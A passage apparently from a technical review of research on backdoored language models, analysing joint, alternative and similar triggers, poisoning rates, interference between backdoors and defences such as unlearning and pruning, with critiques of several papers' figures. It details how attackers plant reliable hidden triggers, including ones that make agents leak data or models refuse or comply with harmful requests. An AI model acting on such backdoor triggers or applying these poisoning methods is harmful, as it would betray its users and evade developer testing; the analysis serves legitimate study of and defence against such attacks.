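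The attacker first added only poisoned examples with two keys, one in the instruction and one in the text. These examples equaled 10% of the training data. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, then answered "joy" to every message with both keys. It also answered "joy" to 99.96% of messages with only the text key, but to just 1.86% of those with only the instruction key. The model had learned to treat the text key alone as the trigger, although the attacker had meant to require both.

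The linear classifier described earlier helps explain this. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ equal 1 if the corresponding key is present, and let $z_0$ be the score of the rest of the text. To represent a combination, the classifier needs an extra term:

$$
z = z_0 + w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_{AB}\,x_A x_B .
$$

Suppose the attacker wants a negative score. Without the $w_{AB}$ term, weights of −2 on each key would lower a text's score from 3 to 1 with one key and to −1 with both, as intended. But a text that starts at 1 would flip after one key, and a text that starts at 5 would not flip even with both. For the trigger to work reliably with both keys and not with just one, $w_A$ and $w_B$ must be near zero and $w_{AB}$ strongly negative. If every poisoned example contains both keys, many combinations of the three weights fit equally well, including one that relies on a single key. Correctly labelled examples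 with exactly one key rule out the unwanted combinations.

Huang and colleagues added such counterexamples, which they call negative samples. At the 10% rate, either key alone in its usual place then falsely activated the backdoor in less than 3% of cases. The researchers wanted the backdoor to require one key in the instruction and one in the text, but it still activated in 44% of cases when both were in the instruction and 23% when both were in the text. They therefore added three more sets of counterexamples with the keys in the wrong places.

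With all five sets and a poisoning rate of 3%, LLaMA-7B reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and no partial or misplaced trigger activated the backdoor more than 2.06% of the time. An unpoisoned model wrongly answered "joy" to 2.2–3.0% of the same inputs, so these false activations did not exceed the base rate. Accuracy on clean messages was 93.0%, compared with 92.0% for the unpoisoned model. At a poisoning rate of 10%, five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters all had ASRs near 100% on three datasets, with few false activations.

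The attacker needs to add more data than the 3% figure suggests. Each of the five sets of counterexamples was as large as the poisoned set, so together they added another 15%. For the 16,000 training messages, that makes about 480 poisoned examples and 2,400 counterexamples. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of keys, because $n$ keys have $2^n - 2$ partial combinations, which is two for two keys and 30 for five. Huang and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training, although the attack itself works through the added examples.

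The results were less stable at low poisoning rates. For a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97% at a poisoning rate of 3%, 50% at 5% and 100% at 10%. The researchers suspect that a model sometimes learns too much from the counterexamples and becomes less likely to respond to the keys. They also conclude that larger models need more poison, but the evidence for this is weak. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 70% and the 7-billion-parameter model only 28%.

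An attacker who can only contribute data can also create a joint trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) combined a particular word with a minimum input length. To 3,000 clean examples they added 300 with both features and the attacker's output, plus 600 counterexamples, of which 300 had only the word and 300 had only the length. Although the training data covered every combination of the two features, the model still began to respond to the word in inputs that were too short. A word is a more distinct feature than length, and the model relied on it too much. Concentrating the counterexamples near the minimum length largely restored the requirement for both features.

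### Triggers spread over a conversation

The keys of a joint trigger can also arrive in different messages. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the open models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on conversations in which the user's first two messages each contained a key. They trained the models to refuse to help after the second message. They also included conversations with only one key and a normal answer. The table shows how often some of these models refused, with the poisoning rate in the first column. The "neither" column gives the base rate.

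| Model, keys and poisoning rate | Neither | First key only | Second key only | Both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare tokens, 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Mistral-7B, names, 5% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare tokens, 5% | 35.5% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare tokens, 10% | 13.7% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare tokens, 20% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 99.7% |

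Mistral-7B came close to learning a true joint trigger. Llama-3-8B did so only with much more poison. At 5% poison, it refused about a third of all conversations, so a single key made almost no difference. At 10%, the second key alone did partially activate the backdoor, raising refusals from 14% to 60%.

Further tests on Mistral-7B examined what rule the model had learned. Swapping the two names left the ASR at 86–98%, so their order hardly mattered. Delaying the second key until the third message lowered the ASR to 12–76%, depending on the keys and the poisoning rate. Repeating the first key and omitting the second activated the backdoor less than 0.3% of the time with names, but 19–74% of the time with rare tokens. The models with rare tokens seem to have partly learned to respond to two rare tokens rather than to the specific pair. A truth table with four columns would not reveal this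 error because it doesn't include repeated keys.

### One representation for several words

*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes several words act as one trigger. The attack is designed to reach users with different vocabularies. Americans write "truck" where British users write "lorry", so a backdoor triggered by only one of these words would miss many users.

The attacker first searches for an embedding that leads the model to the target output. This embedding need not correspond to any real word. The attacker then trains the model to respond to it and moves the embeddings of chosen words towards it. Each of these words now triggers the same backdoor, and the attacker can add another word by changing its embedding, without retraining the rest of the model.

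Yan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every trigger word had an attack success rate of 100% on the four classification datasets, but ordinary backdoors did nearly as well, with 95–100%. The main gain was speed, since adding a word took about half a second, while retraining an ordinary backdoor took several minutes. In a test with ten common words on a text-generation task, the false activation rate was 1%, compared with 18–86% for an attack with ordinary triggers.

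The EmbedX attacker controls all the data and the whole training process, and changes embeddings directly, so the attack goes beyond data poisoning. EmbedX shows that one representation can serve many triggers, but it is not evidence for Sivapiromrat and colleagues' claim that a model forms a shared representation by itself when the poisoned data contain similar triggers.

### Reach and accidental activation

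Alternative triggers widen the set of inputs that activate a backdoor, and joint triggers narrow it. If two words each occur in 1% of ordinary prompts, independently of each other, at least one occurs in 1.99% of prompts and both occur in 0.01%. An attacker who relies on unsuspecting users to activate the backdoor benefits from the wider set, but developers are also more likely to come across the behaviour in routine tests. Joint triggers are more useful to an attacker who can insert them personally, because ordinary users rarely activate the backdoor by accident.

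*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this narrowing in AI agents backdoored to leak data. Backdoors with a one-word trigger activated falsely on 0.8–1.2% of 5,000 general queries. Requiring two words lowered the rate to 0.2–0.3%, and the attack success rate stayed above 94% in every configuration. The reduction is useful to an attacker but far smaller than the independence calculation suggests. Related words tend to occur together, and the model may also respond to part of the combination.

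Joint triggers can also be harder to spot in a prompt. In Huang and colleagues' emotion experiment, putting two keys in the message raised its perplexity by about 1,294 on average, while putting one in the message and one in the instruction raised the message's perplexity by only 572. But this advantage depends on a filter that checks the instruction and message separately. Over the whole prompt, the split keys raised perplexity by 27, compared with 22 or 31 when both keys were in the same part.

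Neither arrangement is always more effective. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, tested both on four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When the target was to change the sentiment of a generated answer, joint triggers had ASRs of 63–91% and alternative triggers only 12–28%. When the target was a fixed refusal, alternative triggers did slightly better, with 90–96% against 82–90%. These tests only compared prompts that had the trigger with prompts that had none, so a joint trigger could have scored just as well if one part of it was enough to activate the backdoor, as in the first experiment of Huang and colleagues.

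### One attacker or several

Triggers can also enter the model in different ways. Sivapiromrat and colleagues mixed the poisoned data for all their triggers into one training set, as a single attacker would. Several attackers could also poison the same data independently or one after another, as Li, He and colleagues (2024) did with image classifiers in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*.

Attackers who don't know about each other would most naturally create separate trigger-behaviour pairs, since their goals are likely to differ. If they happen to want the same behaviour, any one of their triggers will produce it. A joint trigger requires coordination, because someone must write training examples that contain all of its parts.

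The timing matters even with one attacker. When Yan and colleagues retrained models to add ordinary triggers one at a time, the ASR of the earlier triggers fell by roughly 10–40%, and the drop grew as they added more. This does not contradict the finding of Sivapiromrat and colleagues that triggers can coexist, because their finding applies to triggers the model learns together.

Some models contain triggers planted at different stages of training. Gaperon is a family of French-English models whose developers planted triggers during pretraining that switch the output to French or German, for researchers to study. Bouger and colleagues later added six more backdoors through further pretraining. A defender who examined only the later data would miss the two original triggers.

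### Is "James Bond" one trigger or two?

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested each word of "James Bond" separately in the model trained on this phrase only. "James" alone scored well above the base rate but far below the full phrase, and "Bond" alone scored nearly the same. This fits neither alternative triggers, which should each have worked about as well as the full phrase, nor joint triggers, which should each have stayed near the base rate.

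The strict "and" rule also fails when both words are present, because the ASR depends on their order and the distance between them. Reversing the words reduced it considerably, and placing twenty other tokens between them reduced it to 44%, about the same as "James" alone. Simple addition doesn't explain the 44% either, since the second word contributed almost nothing at that distance.

"James Bond" is better described as one trigger that the model learned imprecisely. The attacker always used it as a fixed phrase, whereas Huang and colleagues varied the positions of their keys within separate parts of the prompt. The poisoned data also contained no counterexamples designed to stop "James" or "Bond" from working alone. On this reading, "James" is a fuzzy trigger, a partial version that still activates the backdoor. The model trained on "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" then has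 three alternative triggers, even though it may respond to some of the six words separately.

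## Whether backdoors in one model interfere with each other

A model with three alternative triggers has to learn three associations. Learning the others could lower the first trigger's attack success rate (interference). One trigger could also activate a backdoor that the attacker planted with another (cross-activation).

### Three names in one model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested for interference on LLaMA 3.2-3B, Qwen 2.5-3B and Gemma 2-2B, three open models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned all the weights for ten passes through a training set of ten tasks with about 500 examples each. Each trigger appeared in 150 poisoned examples, or 3% of the data, spread evenly over three sentiment tasks and two toxicity tasks. Models with all three triggers received 450 poisoned examples, which made up 9% of the full training set and about 18% of the data for the five poisoned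 tasks.

For each base model, the researchers trained a separate version on each trigger alone and another on all three together. They tested every version on classification tasks that were not in the training data. The untrained phrase "Tom Jerry" again gives the base rate. The table shows the ASR in percent.

| Model and training | James Bond | Martin King | Paris France | Tom Jerry (untrained) |
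|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, triggers alone | 89.45 | 90.11 | 91.67 | 19.87 |
| LLaMA, triggers together | 88.21 | 90.23 | 91.47 | 20.98 |
| Gemma, triggers alone | 98.55 | 95.88 | 94.44 | 20.11 |
| Gemma, triggers together | 98.82 | 96.54 | 94.92 | 21.73 |
| Qwen, triggers alone | 89.05 | 90.88 | 91.18 | 18.76 |
| Qwen, triggers together | 89.12 | 92.33 | 90.72 | 18.37 |

Training the triggers together made almost no difference. Scores rose slightly in six of the nine comparisons and fell slightly in three, and the average change was 0.1 points. These changes are probably noise, because elsewhere in the paper LLaMA and Qwen models trained only on "James Bond" score 2.7 and 2.6 points lower than they do here. The experiment can therefore rule out a large loss but not a loss of a point or two.

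Seeing three different pairs of names with the wrong label did not teach the models to apply that label to any pair of names, at least judging by "Tom Jerry". If it had, the rate in that column would be far above 20%, but it rose by at most 1.6 points. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also take the stable base rate as evidence that the extra triggers did not harm general performance. But this rate counts only errors towards the attacker's label, so it would miss errors in the other direction.

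### When triggers should affect each other

A simplified detector shows why this experiment was unlikely to find interference. Suppose the model represents each trigger as a vector $h$ and computes a score $w \cdot h$ for the attacker's label. One training step on a poisoned example with trigger B adds $\eta\,e\,h_B$ to $w$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $e$ is the size of the error. The score for trigger A then changes by

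$$
\Delta s_A = \eta\, e\,(h_A \cdot h_B).
$$

If the two vectors don't overlap, their product is zero and training on B doesn't change the response to A. If they overlap and both triggers have the same target, training on B also strengthens the response to A. If they overlap but the triggers have different targets, training on B weakens the response to A, because each step towards B's target moves the model away from A's.

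All three name triggers had the same target, so in this simple picture they could only help each other or have no effect. They could still have competed for the model's limited capacity, but the results show no sign of that. Triggers with different targets would be a harder test.

### Comments and code structure as triggers

Researchers ran such a test in July 2026 on CodeGen-350M, a small Salesforce model that writes Python. They trained small add-ons to the weights on 17,715 Python functions, some of which they had poisoned with a trigger and a line of malicious code. Three triggers were comments like those developers often leave in their code. The other five were changes to the code's structure: a renamed variable, a renamed function, a number rewritten as a sum, an assertion that is always true, and a block that never runs. The researchers report 61 variants of the model, but the configurations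 they list add up to 51.

With 5% of the data poisoned, each comment trigger had an attack success rate of 88–95% when trained alone and lost 0.5 to 1.5 points when trained with the other two. The structural triggers had success rates of 40–67% alone and lost 11.5 to 31 points when trained with the other four. The researchers concluded that the structural triggers compete destructively for the add-on's limited capacity.

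However, they divided a fixed number of poisoned examples equally among the triggers. At the 5% rate, a structural trigger trained alone had 885 poisoned examples, while each of the five trained together had only 177. Their results at other poisoning rates allow a fairer comparison.

| Structural triggers in the model | Total poisoning rate | Poisoned examples per trigger | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
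| One | 1% | 177 | 4.1% |
| Five | 5% | 177 | 31.0% |
| One | 5% | 885 | 52.1% |
| Five | 20% | about 709 | 71.2% |

With 177 examples per trigger, adding four other triggers raised the average attack success rate from 4.1% to 31.0%. Some of that increase isn't specific to the triggers, since the model with five triggers also inserted malicious code after 17.5% of clean prompts. Subtracting this base rate from 31.0% leaves 13.5 points. The reported loss therefore seems to come from splitting the poisoning budget among triggers, and the poisoned examples for one structural trigger seem to have partly trained the model to respond to the others.

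The comment triggers also shared a budget but needed far fewer examples. With 1% of the data poisoned, which allows at most 59 examples per trigger, their average ASR was already 82.8%. It reached about 91% at the 5% rate and then stopped rising. Splitting the budget had little effect on their ASR because each trigger still had more examples than it needed.

### Whether the model can tell its triggers apart

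To measure cross-activation, the researchers showed the model each trigger $i$ and recorded the rate $C_{ij}$ at which it produced the malicious code belonging to trigger $j$. Their specificity index divides the average rate for the correct code by the average rate for the code of another trigger:

$$
\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average of } C_{ii}}{\text{average of } C_{ij} \text{ for } i \neq j}.
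$$

For comment triggers, the averages were 89.3% and 0.33%, which gives an index of 268. For structural triggers, they were 29.2% and 23.4%, which gives 1.25, so the model hardly distinguished one structural trigger from another. The value of 268 is imprecise because its denominator is so small. If each pairing used 200 prompts, as in the main tests, 0.33% is four wrong outputs in 1,200, and two more would have lowered the index to about 180, which is still far above 1.25.

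The structural figure is flawed too, because it overstates confusion between triggers. The five triggers shared only three pieces of malicious code, so some of the outputs counted as confusion were correct. The researchers wrongly say that this makes their estimate of confusion conservative. Two pairs of triggers shared code, which affects four of the 20 off-target rates. If those four were about as high as the on-target average, leaving them out would raise the index to about 1.3. Correcting the error would make the triggers look more specific but would not change the conclusion.

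A model trained on five triggers could confuse them because it learned them all at once. The researchers therefore took models each trained on one structural trigger and tested them on the other four. Four of the five models inserted malicious code after 35–55% of these unfamiliar triggers. The model trained on renamed variables, for example, responded to its own trigger 58% of the time and to the others 42–50% of the time. The researchers inferred that the models had learned to respond to unusual-looking code in general.

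Checking that inference requires the response rate on ordinary code, which the results do not include for these single-trigger models. The model trained on numbers rewritten as sums responded to all five triggers at nearly the same rate, 45–49%. It may have learned to respond to odd code, or it may insert malicious code after nearly half of all prompts.

The fifth model, trained on renamed functions, responded to other triggers at most 7% of the time, but in this test it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% in the main results. The researchers treat it as an exception with a more distinctive trigger, but its backdoor barely worked here, so the test can't show whether the trigger is distinctive.

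### Ten triggers in an image classifier

Researchers can test more triggers in image classifiers and control the triggers' targets better. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues planted ten triggers in models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The triggers ranged from one altered pixel to patterns covering the whole image. Each trigger poisoned 1% of the images, and the researchers averaged the results over four model architectures.

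When all ten triggers had the same target label, the average ASR was 98.5%. For one of the architectures, the researchers also trained each trigger alone. The average ASR was 97.96% alone and 97.95% together, even though each trigger had ten times as much poison when trained alone. As with the comment triggers, there was more than enough poison for all of them.

When the poison was reduced to ten images per trigger, the average ASR fell to 33%, though one trigger still reached 90% and another was below 2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in trigger strength, not to interference. They did not train models with single triggers at these low rates, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

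Triggers interfered most clearly when the attackers had no common target and the researchers assigned target labels at random. Eight triggers still had ASRs of 89% or more. The other two, a small checkerboard and an altered version of it, fell to 52% and 42%, although both had scored nearly 100% with a shared target. The two rates add up to 93%, roughly as expected if the model detected the checkerboard but picked one of the two labels at random. This matches the harmful case in the simplified detector, where triggers overlap but their targets differ.

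Li and colleagues also planted the triggers one after another, training for ten passes through the data on each, and later triggers overwrote earlier ones. The single-pixel trigger's ASR fell from 92% to 41% after they added the checkerboard, and to 2% after the next trigger. This steep fall is surprising because, according to their formal description of the attack, the earlier poison stays in the training data.

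The same experiment produced cross-activation. After training on the single pixel and the checkerboard, the model responded to three further triggers 100% of the time before it had seen any of them in training. Later, one new trigger brought the checkerboard's ASR, which had dropped to 45%, back to 100%. Li and colleagues suspect that these triggers have similar pixel patterns, but they did not test this.

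The paper concludes that existing defences fail against several triggers, but the detectors it tested worked well when all ten triggers had the same target and badly when the targets varied. One such detector, Neural Cleanse, looks for a label that an unusually small change to an image can produce, so no label stands out when every label is a target.

Removal methods showed a similar pattern. When the triggers shared a target, the best method, pruning neurons sensitive to small disturbances, cut the average ASR from 98% to 10% but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine points. When the target depended on the image's true class, or was random, no method brought the average below 49%. The study doesn't include results for the same defences against single triggers, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from having ten triggers. In preliminary tests, combining two types of defence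 reduced the ASR to 3% or less.

A text defence also did better than that conclusion suggests. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) reports tests on film reviews with up to five triggers. Before the defence, every trigger worked every time. Afterwards, the ASR was 6–8% for single-word triggers and 8–25% for sentence triggers. Targets matter less here because the task has only two labels.

### Whether triggers occupy separate regions

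Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer from the stable ASRs of their three trigger names that triggers "occupy distinct and non-conflicting regions in the model's latent space", meaning its internal representations. They did not examine the models' internals to test this inference. The ASRs would look the same whether three names with the same target had separate regions or shared one. In their next experiment, they infer that triggers with similar embeddings share a representation, so the claim of distinct regions can apply only to dissimilar triggers.

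Unlearning offers a better test, because removing one backdoor should leave the others intact if they occupy fully separate regions. Bouger and colleagues trained each of their models with eight trigger-behaviour pairs to ignore one trigger. They used ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained that trigger followed by a normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or the upper- and lower-case triggers also removed the French backdoor. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left every backdoor working, so forgetting caused by further training alone does not explain the result.

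The effect was not universal. Unlearning one of the two fixed sentences hardly affected the French backdoor, and the fixed-sentence backdoors survived almost every attempt to unlearn something else. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours do.

They also measured how each round of unlearning changed the model's internal activity on prompts with a given trigger. The closer this change was to the change from unlearning that trigger directly, the lower the trigger's ASR, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is weaker evidence for shared storage than it seems. Some correlation is expected because a model that stops responding to a trigger, for any reason, will process prompts with that trigger differently.

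Another possible explanation is that all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore any such string. To check this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Unlearning the owl trigger still noticeably weakened the French backdoor, while unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor. The triggers' shared form is therefore not the whole explanation, although they tested only one pair.

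Studies of model internals suggest that backdoors can be separate in one part of a model and share components in another. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal from a trigger that switches Gaperon-8B from English to French. In the middle layers, the signal runs in a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents the language of the text. The final layer then handles it like ordinary French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that such triggers also use many of the attention heads that normally process language. Two backdoors that change the language could therefore have different triggers but depend on the same components to produce their output.

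*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when new backdoors were planted in a model that already had one. The original trigger made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers with "Aha", and two new triggers made it produce a fixed sentence. The triggers' representations differed in the middle layers but were close together in the last one. After the new backdoors were planted, the original trigger often produced the new sentence, so they had overwritten the old backdoor's output without using its trigger. A training term that pulled the two new triggers together strengthened the effect, but the researchers report some overwriting without it.

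Sivapiromrat and colleagues therefore infer too much if they mean that each backdoor is isolated from input to output. Dissimilar triggers may well have separate detectors, which would be enough to explain why the three names coexisted. But the backdoors can still share the parts of the model that produce their outputs, so one backdoor can overwrite another or disappear along with it.

### The conditions for coexistence

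The evidence that backdoors can coexist is strongest when the model can easily distinguish their triggers. The comment triggers remained separate even though each had its own malicious code, while the two checkerboard triggers interfered with each other when their targets differed. Similar triggers can coexist if they share a target, but then they may effectively be one backdoor.

Each trigger also needs enough examples of its own, and the number depends on the target behaviour. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues found that alternative triggers worked well for a fixed refusal but poorly for changing the sentiment of a generated answer. A single-word trigger worked well for both, with attack success rates of 92–95% for refusal and 65–92% for sentiment. Changing sentiment may need more examples per trigger, or the triggers may interfere with each other more when the target behaviour is hard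 to learn. To find out which, researchers would need to train a model on each alternative trigger alone, with the same number of examples.

Capacity probably matters too, but the evidence for it is thinner. Bouger and colleagues flagged as weakly learned seven of the 24 backdoors in their three smaller models, which have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, but only two of the 24 in their three models with 8 billion parameters. Most of these weak backdoors changed the text to upper or lower case, which may simply be hard for a small model to learn. The researchers did not train each backdoor on its own, so competition among the eight in each model remains only a possible cause.

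Triggers coexist more reliably when the model learns them together. Poison added later overwrote earlier backdoors in the image classifiers and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but Gaperon's two original triggers still worked after Bouger and colleagues added six more.

The three names that Sivapiromrat and colleagues used as triggers met all of these conditions. They were easy to tell apart, each had 150 examples for a simple target, and they were added to the model together. The result is credible for that case, but it does not extend to attackers who poison a model one after another or who use similar triggers for different purposes.

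## Whether similar triggers strengthen each other

Sivapiromrat and colleagues first tested three dissimilar names, then trained models on triggers that resemble each other. The second experiment is their basis for claiming that multiple triggers make a model more vulnerable. In it, the models also responded to fragments of a trigger and to triggers whose words were far apart.

### The argument for amplification

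The researchers tested a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" alone. When they replaced one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", the ASR fell but remained notable. They infer that the model responds to a neighbourhood of the embedding space around the trigger, not only to the exact phrase. A second trigger from the same neighbourhood should then train some of the same weights. The neighbourhoods of several such triggers would merge into one larger region, and the model would respond to anything inside it. An attacker who picks similar triggers would therefore get a stronger and broader backdoor without using more poisoned examples per trigger.

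The evidence from substitutions is weaker than it looks, because "Bond" alone had an ASR of about 41% in this model. "Jim Bond" could have about the same ASR even if "Jim" contributed nothing. Replacing "James" with an unrelated word would show whether similarity matters, but Sivapiromrat and colleagues discuss only similar substitutes. The rest of the argument depends on the models they trained with several triggers.

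### Choosing triggers near "James Bond"

To find similar triggers, the researchers first compressed the model's token embeddings to 128 dimensions, because distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions. For each word of "James Bond", they retrieved the 100 tokens with the most similar embeddings. They paired tokens from the two lists and looked for pairs whose average embedding,

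$$
m(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_a + e_b),
$$

was close to the average for "James" and "Bond". "Jim Bar" and "John Land" are two of the results. They sorted the new triggers by closeness into a Top 1–10, a Top 11–50 and a Top 51–100 group (close, moderate and distant below). Each multi-trigger model learned "James Bond" together with triggers sampled from one group.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues do not state how many triggers each model had, but their figures suggest three. In a later experiment, they report the average ASR over all the triggers used to train the close-trigger models: 90.29% for LLaMA and 98.52% for Gemma. These equal the averages for "James Bond" and the two added triggers whose results they print. If each trigger again had 150 poisoned examples, the multi-trigger models were trained on 450 and the "James Bond" model on only 150.

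If the ranks refer to pairs, even the "distant" group comes from the closest 1% of the 10,000 pairs that two lists of 100 tokens give. "Martin King" and "Paris France" are probably better examples of unrelated triggers, but the researchers report no tests of fragments for the model trained on them.

### Fragments of a trigger

The table shows the ASR in percent for the full trigger and for each of its words.

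| Model and input | "James Bond" only | With close triggers | With moderate triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, James Bond | 86.76 | 88.16 | 88.47 | 88.21 |
| LLaMA, James | 42.73 | 70.90 | 52.12 | 43.00 |
| LLaMA, Bond | 40.76 | 51.81 | 46.43 | 44.81 |
| Qwen, James Bond | 86.43 | 89.23 | 87.41 | 88.78 |
| Qwen, James | 43.21 | 71.73 | 51.06 | 43.58 |
| Qwen, Bond | 41.82 | 52.61 | 45.62 | 43.41 |
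| Gemma, James Bond | 98.26 | 98.13 | 99.17 | 98.81 |
| Gemma, James | 49.86 | 80.11 | 69.52 | 53.49 |
| Gemma, Bond | 47.32 | 60.38 | 55.47 | 51.65 |

The result for "James" alone is the best evidence that similarity has an effect. In LLaMA, its ASR rises from 42.73% in the single-trigger model to 70.90% with close triggers, but only to 43.00% with distant ones. If the base rate is 20%, "James" flips about 64% of the inputs that the close-trigger model would otherwise get right, more than twice the share in the single-trigger model. The close-trigger model also received three times as much poison as the single-trigger model, so comparing those two can't isolate the effect of similarity. But the distant-trigger model presumably received as much poison as the close-trigger model, so the amount of poison can't explain the gap of 27 to 28 points between them. In all three models, both words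 have the highest ASR with close triggers and the lowest with distant ones.

The full trigger's ASR in LLaMA rose by 1.4 points with close triggers and by about the same amount with distant ones. That rise is smaller than the 2.7-point gap between the paper's own two results for LLaMA trained on "James Bond" alone. In Gemma, close triggers lowered the ASR slightly. These results give no real support to the claim that similar triggers make each other more effective when the full trigger is present. However, the ASR had little room to rise, especially in Gemma, so a fair test would use so few poisoned examples that a single trigger works only some of the time.

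"James" also gained more than "Bond" did (28 to 30 points, compared with 11 to 13). This may be because "James", "Jim" and "John" are all common first names, while "Bond", "Bar" and "Land" have less in common. A model can fit all three triggers by responding to the first name and giving less weight to the word after it. If so, similar embeddings matter because they pick out words of the same kind. The experiment can't separate the effect of similar embeddings from the effect of using the same kind of word, since a name's nearest neighbours are likely to be other names.

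The researchers report results for the untrained phrase "Tom Jerry" only in their first experiment, so the close-trigger model lacks a base rate for comparison. If that model had learned to mislabel texts that contain any first name, its rate for "Tom Jerry" would be far above 20%, and the backdoor would be even broader than they describe. A similarly high rate on texts without any name would instead suggest general damage to the model.

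They also give a single figure for each cell, with no spread across repeated runs, and only two sampled triggers per model represent each group. Chance could easily explain the differences of one or two points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points in three different models.

### Words between the two names

In a second test, Sivapiromrat and colleagues inserted up to 20 words between "James" and "Bond", as in "James Super Henry Bond". The table again shows the ASR in percent.

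| Model and training | No words between | 1 word | 2 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, "James Bond" only | 86.76 | 74.28 | 50.00 | 43.72 |
| LLaMA, with close triggers | 88.16 | 89.09 | 89.78 | 86.43 |
| LLaMA, with distant triggers | 88.21 | 70.34 | 51.12 | 45.73 |
| Qwen, "James Bond" only | 86.43 | 78.19 | 54.28 | 47.03 |
| Qwen, with close triggers | 89.23 | 88.96 | 88.38 | 87.53 |
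| Qwen, with distant triggers | 88.78 | 65.39 | 61.33 | 44.11 |
| Gemma, "James Bond" only | 98.26 | 90.56 | 70.24 | 50.12 |
| Gemma, with close triggers | 98.13 | 99.12 | 98.98 | 97.22 |
| Gemma, with distant triggers | 98.81 | 88.34 | 65.73 | 56.23 |

The table leaves out the moderate group and the results for three inserted words because some of those figures look like copying errors. For the moderate group, LLaMA and Gemma have identical ASRs with three inserted words (73.44%) and with twenty (65.32%). For the distant group, LLaMA and Qwen both have 48.73% with three inserted words. Three such matches are hard to explain as coincidence. No figures repeat across models in the single-trigger and close-trigger columns, which matter most here.

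Putting twenty words between "James" and "Bond" halves the ASR in the single-trigger LLaMA but barely changes it in the close-trigger one. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that similar triggers strengthen long-range dependencies, so that the model links "James" to a "Bond" much later in the text. But "James" alone already has an ASR of 71% in the close-trigger model, so the model may be responding to each name separately.

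A calculation that is not in their paper shows how far separate responses would go. Let $b$ be the base rate, and let $p_J$ and $p_B$ be the ASRs of "James" and "Bond" alone. An input keeps its correct label if the model would have got it right anyway and neither name flips it. If the names act independently, the ASR with both is

$$
p_{JB} = 1 - (1-b)\cdot\frac{1-p_J}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-p_B}{1-b}
= 1 - \frac{(1-p_J)(1-p_B)}{1-b}.
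$$

With $b = 0.20$, the close-trigger LLaMA has $p_J = 0.709$ and $p_B = 0.518$, so the formula predicts an ASR of about 82%. The table compares such predictions with the results for 20 inserted words.

| Model and training | "James" alone | Predicted for two independent names | Observed with 20 words between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, "James Bond" only | 43% | 58% | 44% |
| LLaMA, with close triggers | 71% | 82% | 86% |
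| Qwen, "James Bond" only | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| Qwen, with close triggers | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Gemma, "James Bond" only | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemma, with close triggers | 80% | 90% | 97% |

If the two names acted independently, they would still produce all but 4 to 7 percentage points of the attack success rate (ASR) observed in the close-trigger models. The high ASR therefore does not prove that the model links the names across the distance between them.

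However, the same formula overestimates the ASR of the single-trigger models by 12 to 17 points. A distant "Bond" added almost nothing to "James", perhaps because both names flip the same easily flipped reviews. If the names overlapped as completely in the close-trigger LLaMA, its ASR would be about 71%, 15 points below the observed 86%. So the link remains possible, but the result is weaker evidence for it than the contrast in the table suggests.

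Another problem is that the inserted words included first names such as "Henry" and "Mary". The researchers regard these names as neutral, but they may affect a model that has learned to respond to "James", "Jim" and "John" on their own. Testing the same 20 words without "James" and "Bond" would show how much those words contribute, and testing "James" followed by the 20 words would show whether the later "Bond" matters.

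### Single triggers are already fuzzy

A backdoor trained with a single trigger can also respond to parts of it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in models from three families, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They then drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens for each possible size and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time, and that token could be a punctuation mark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less susceptible. They saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

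Other experiments split triggers by characters. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models to comply with harmful requests, using three attacks with different triggers. They tested each trigger and ten fragments of it on 50 requests. In Llama 2, the full triggers worked on 66–70% of requests and the fragments on 30–70%. In Qwen 2.5, the full triggers worked on 38–58% and the fragments on 6–60%.

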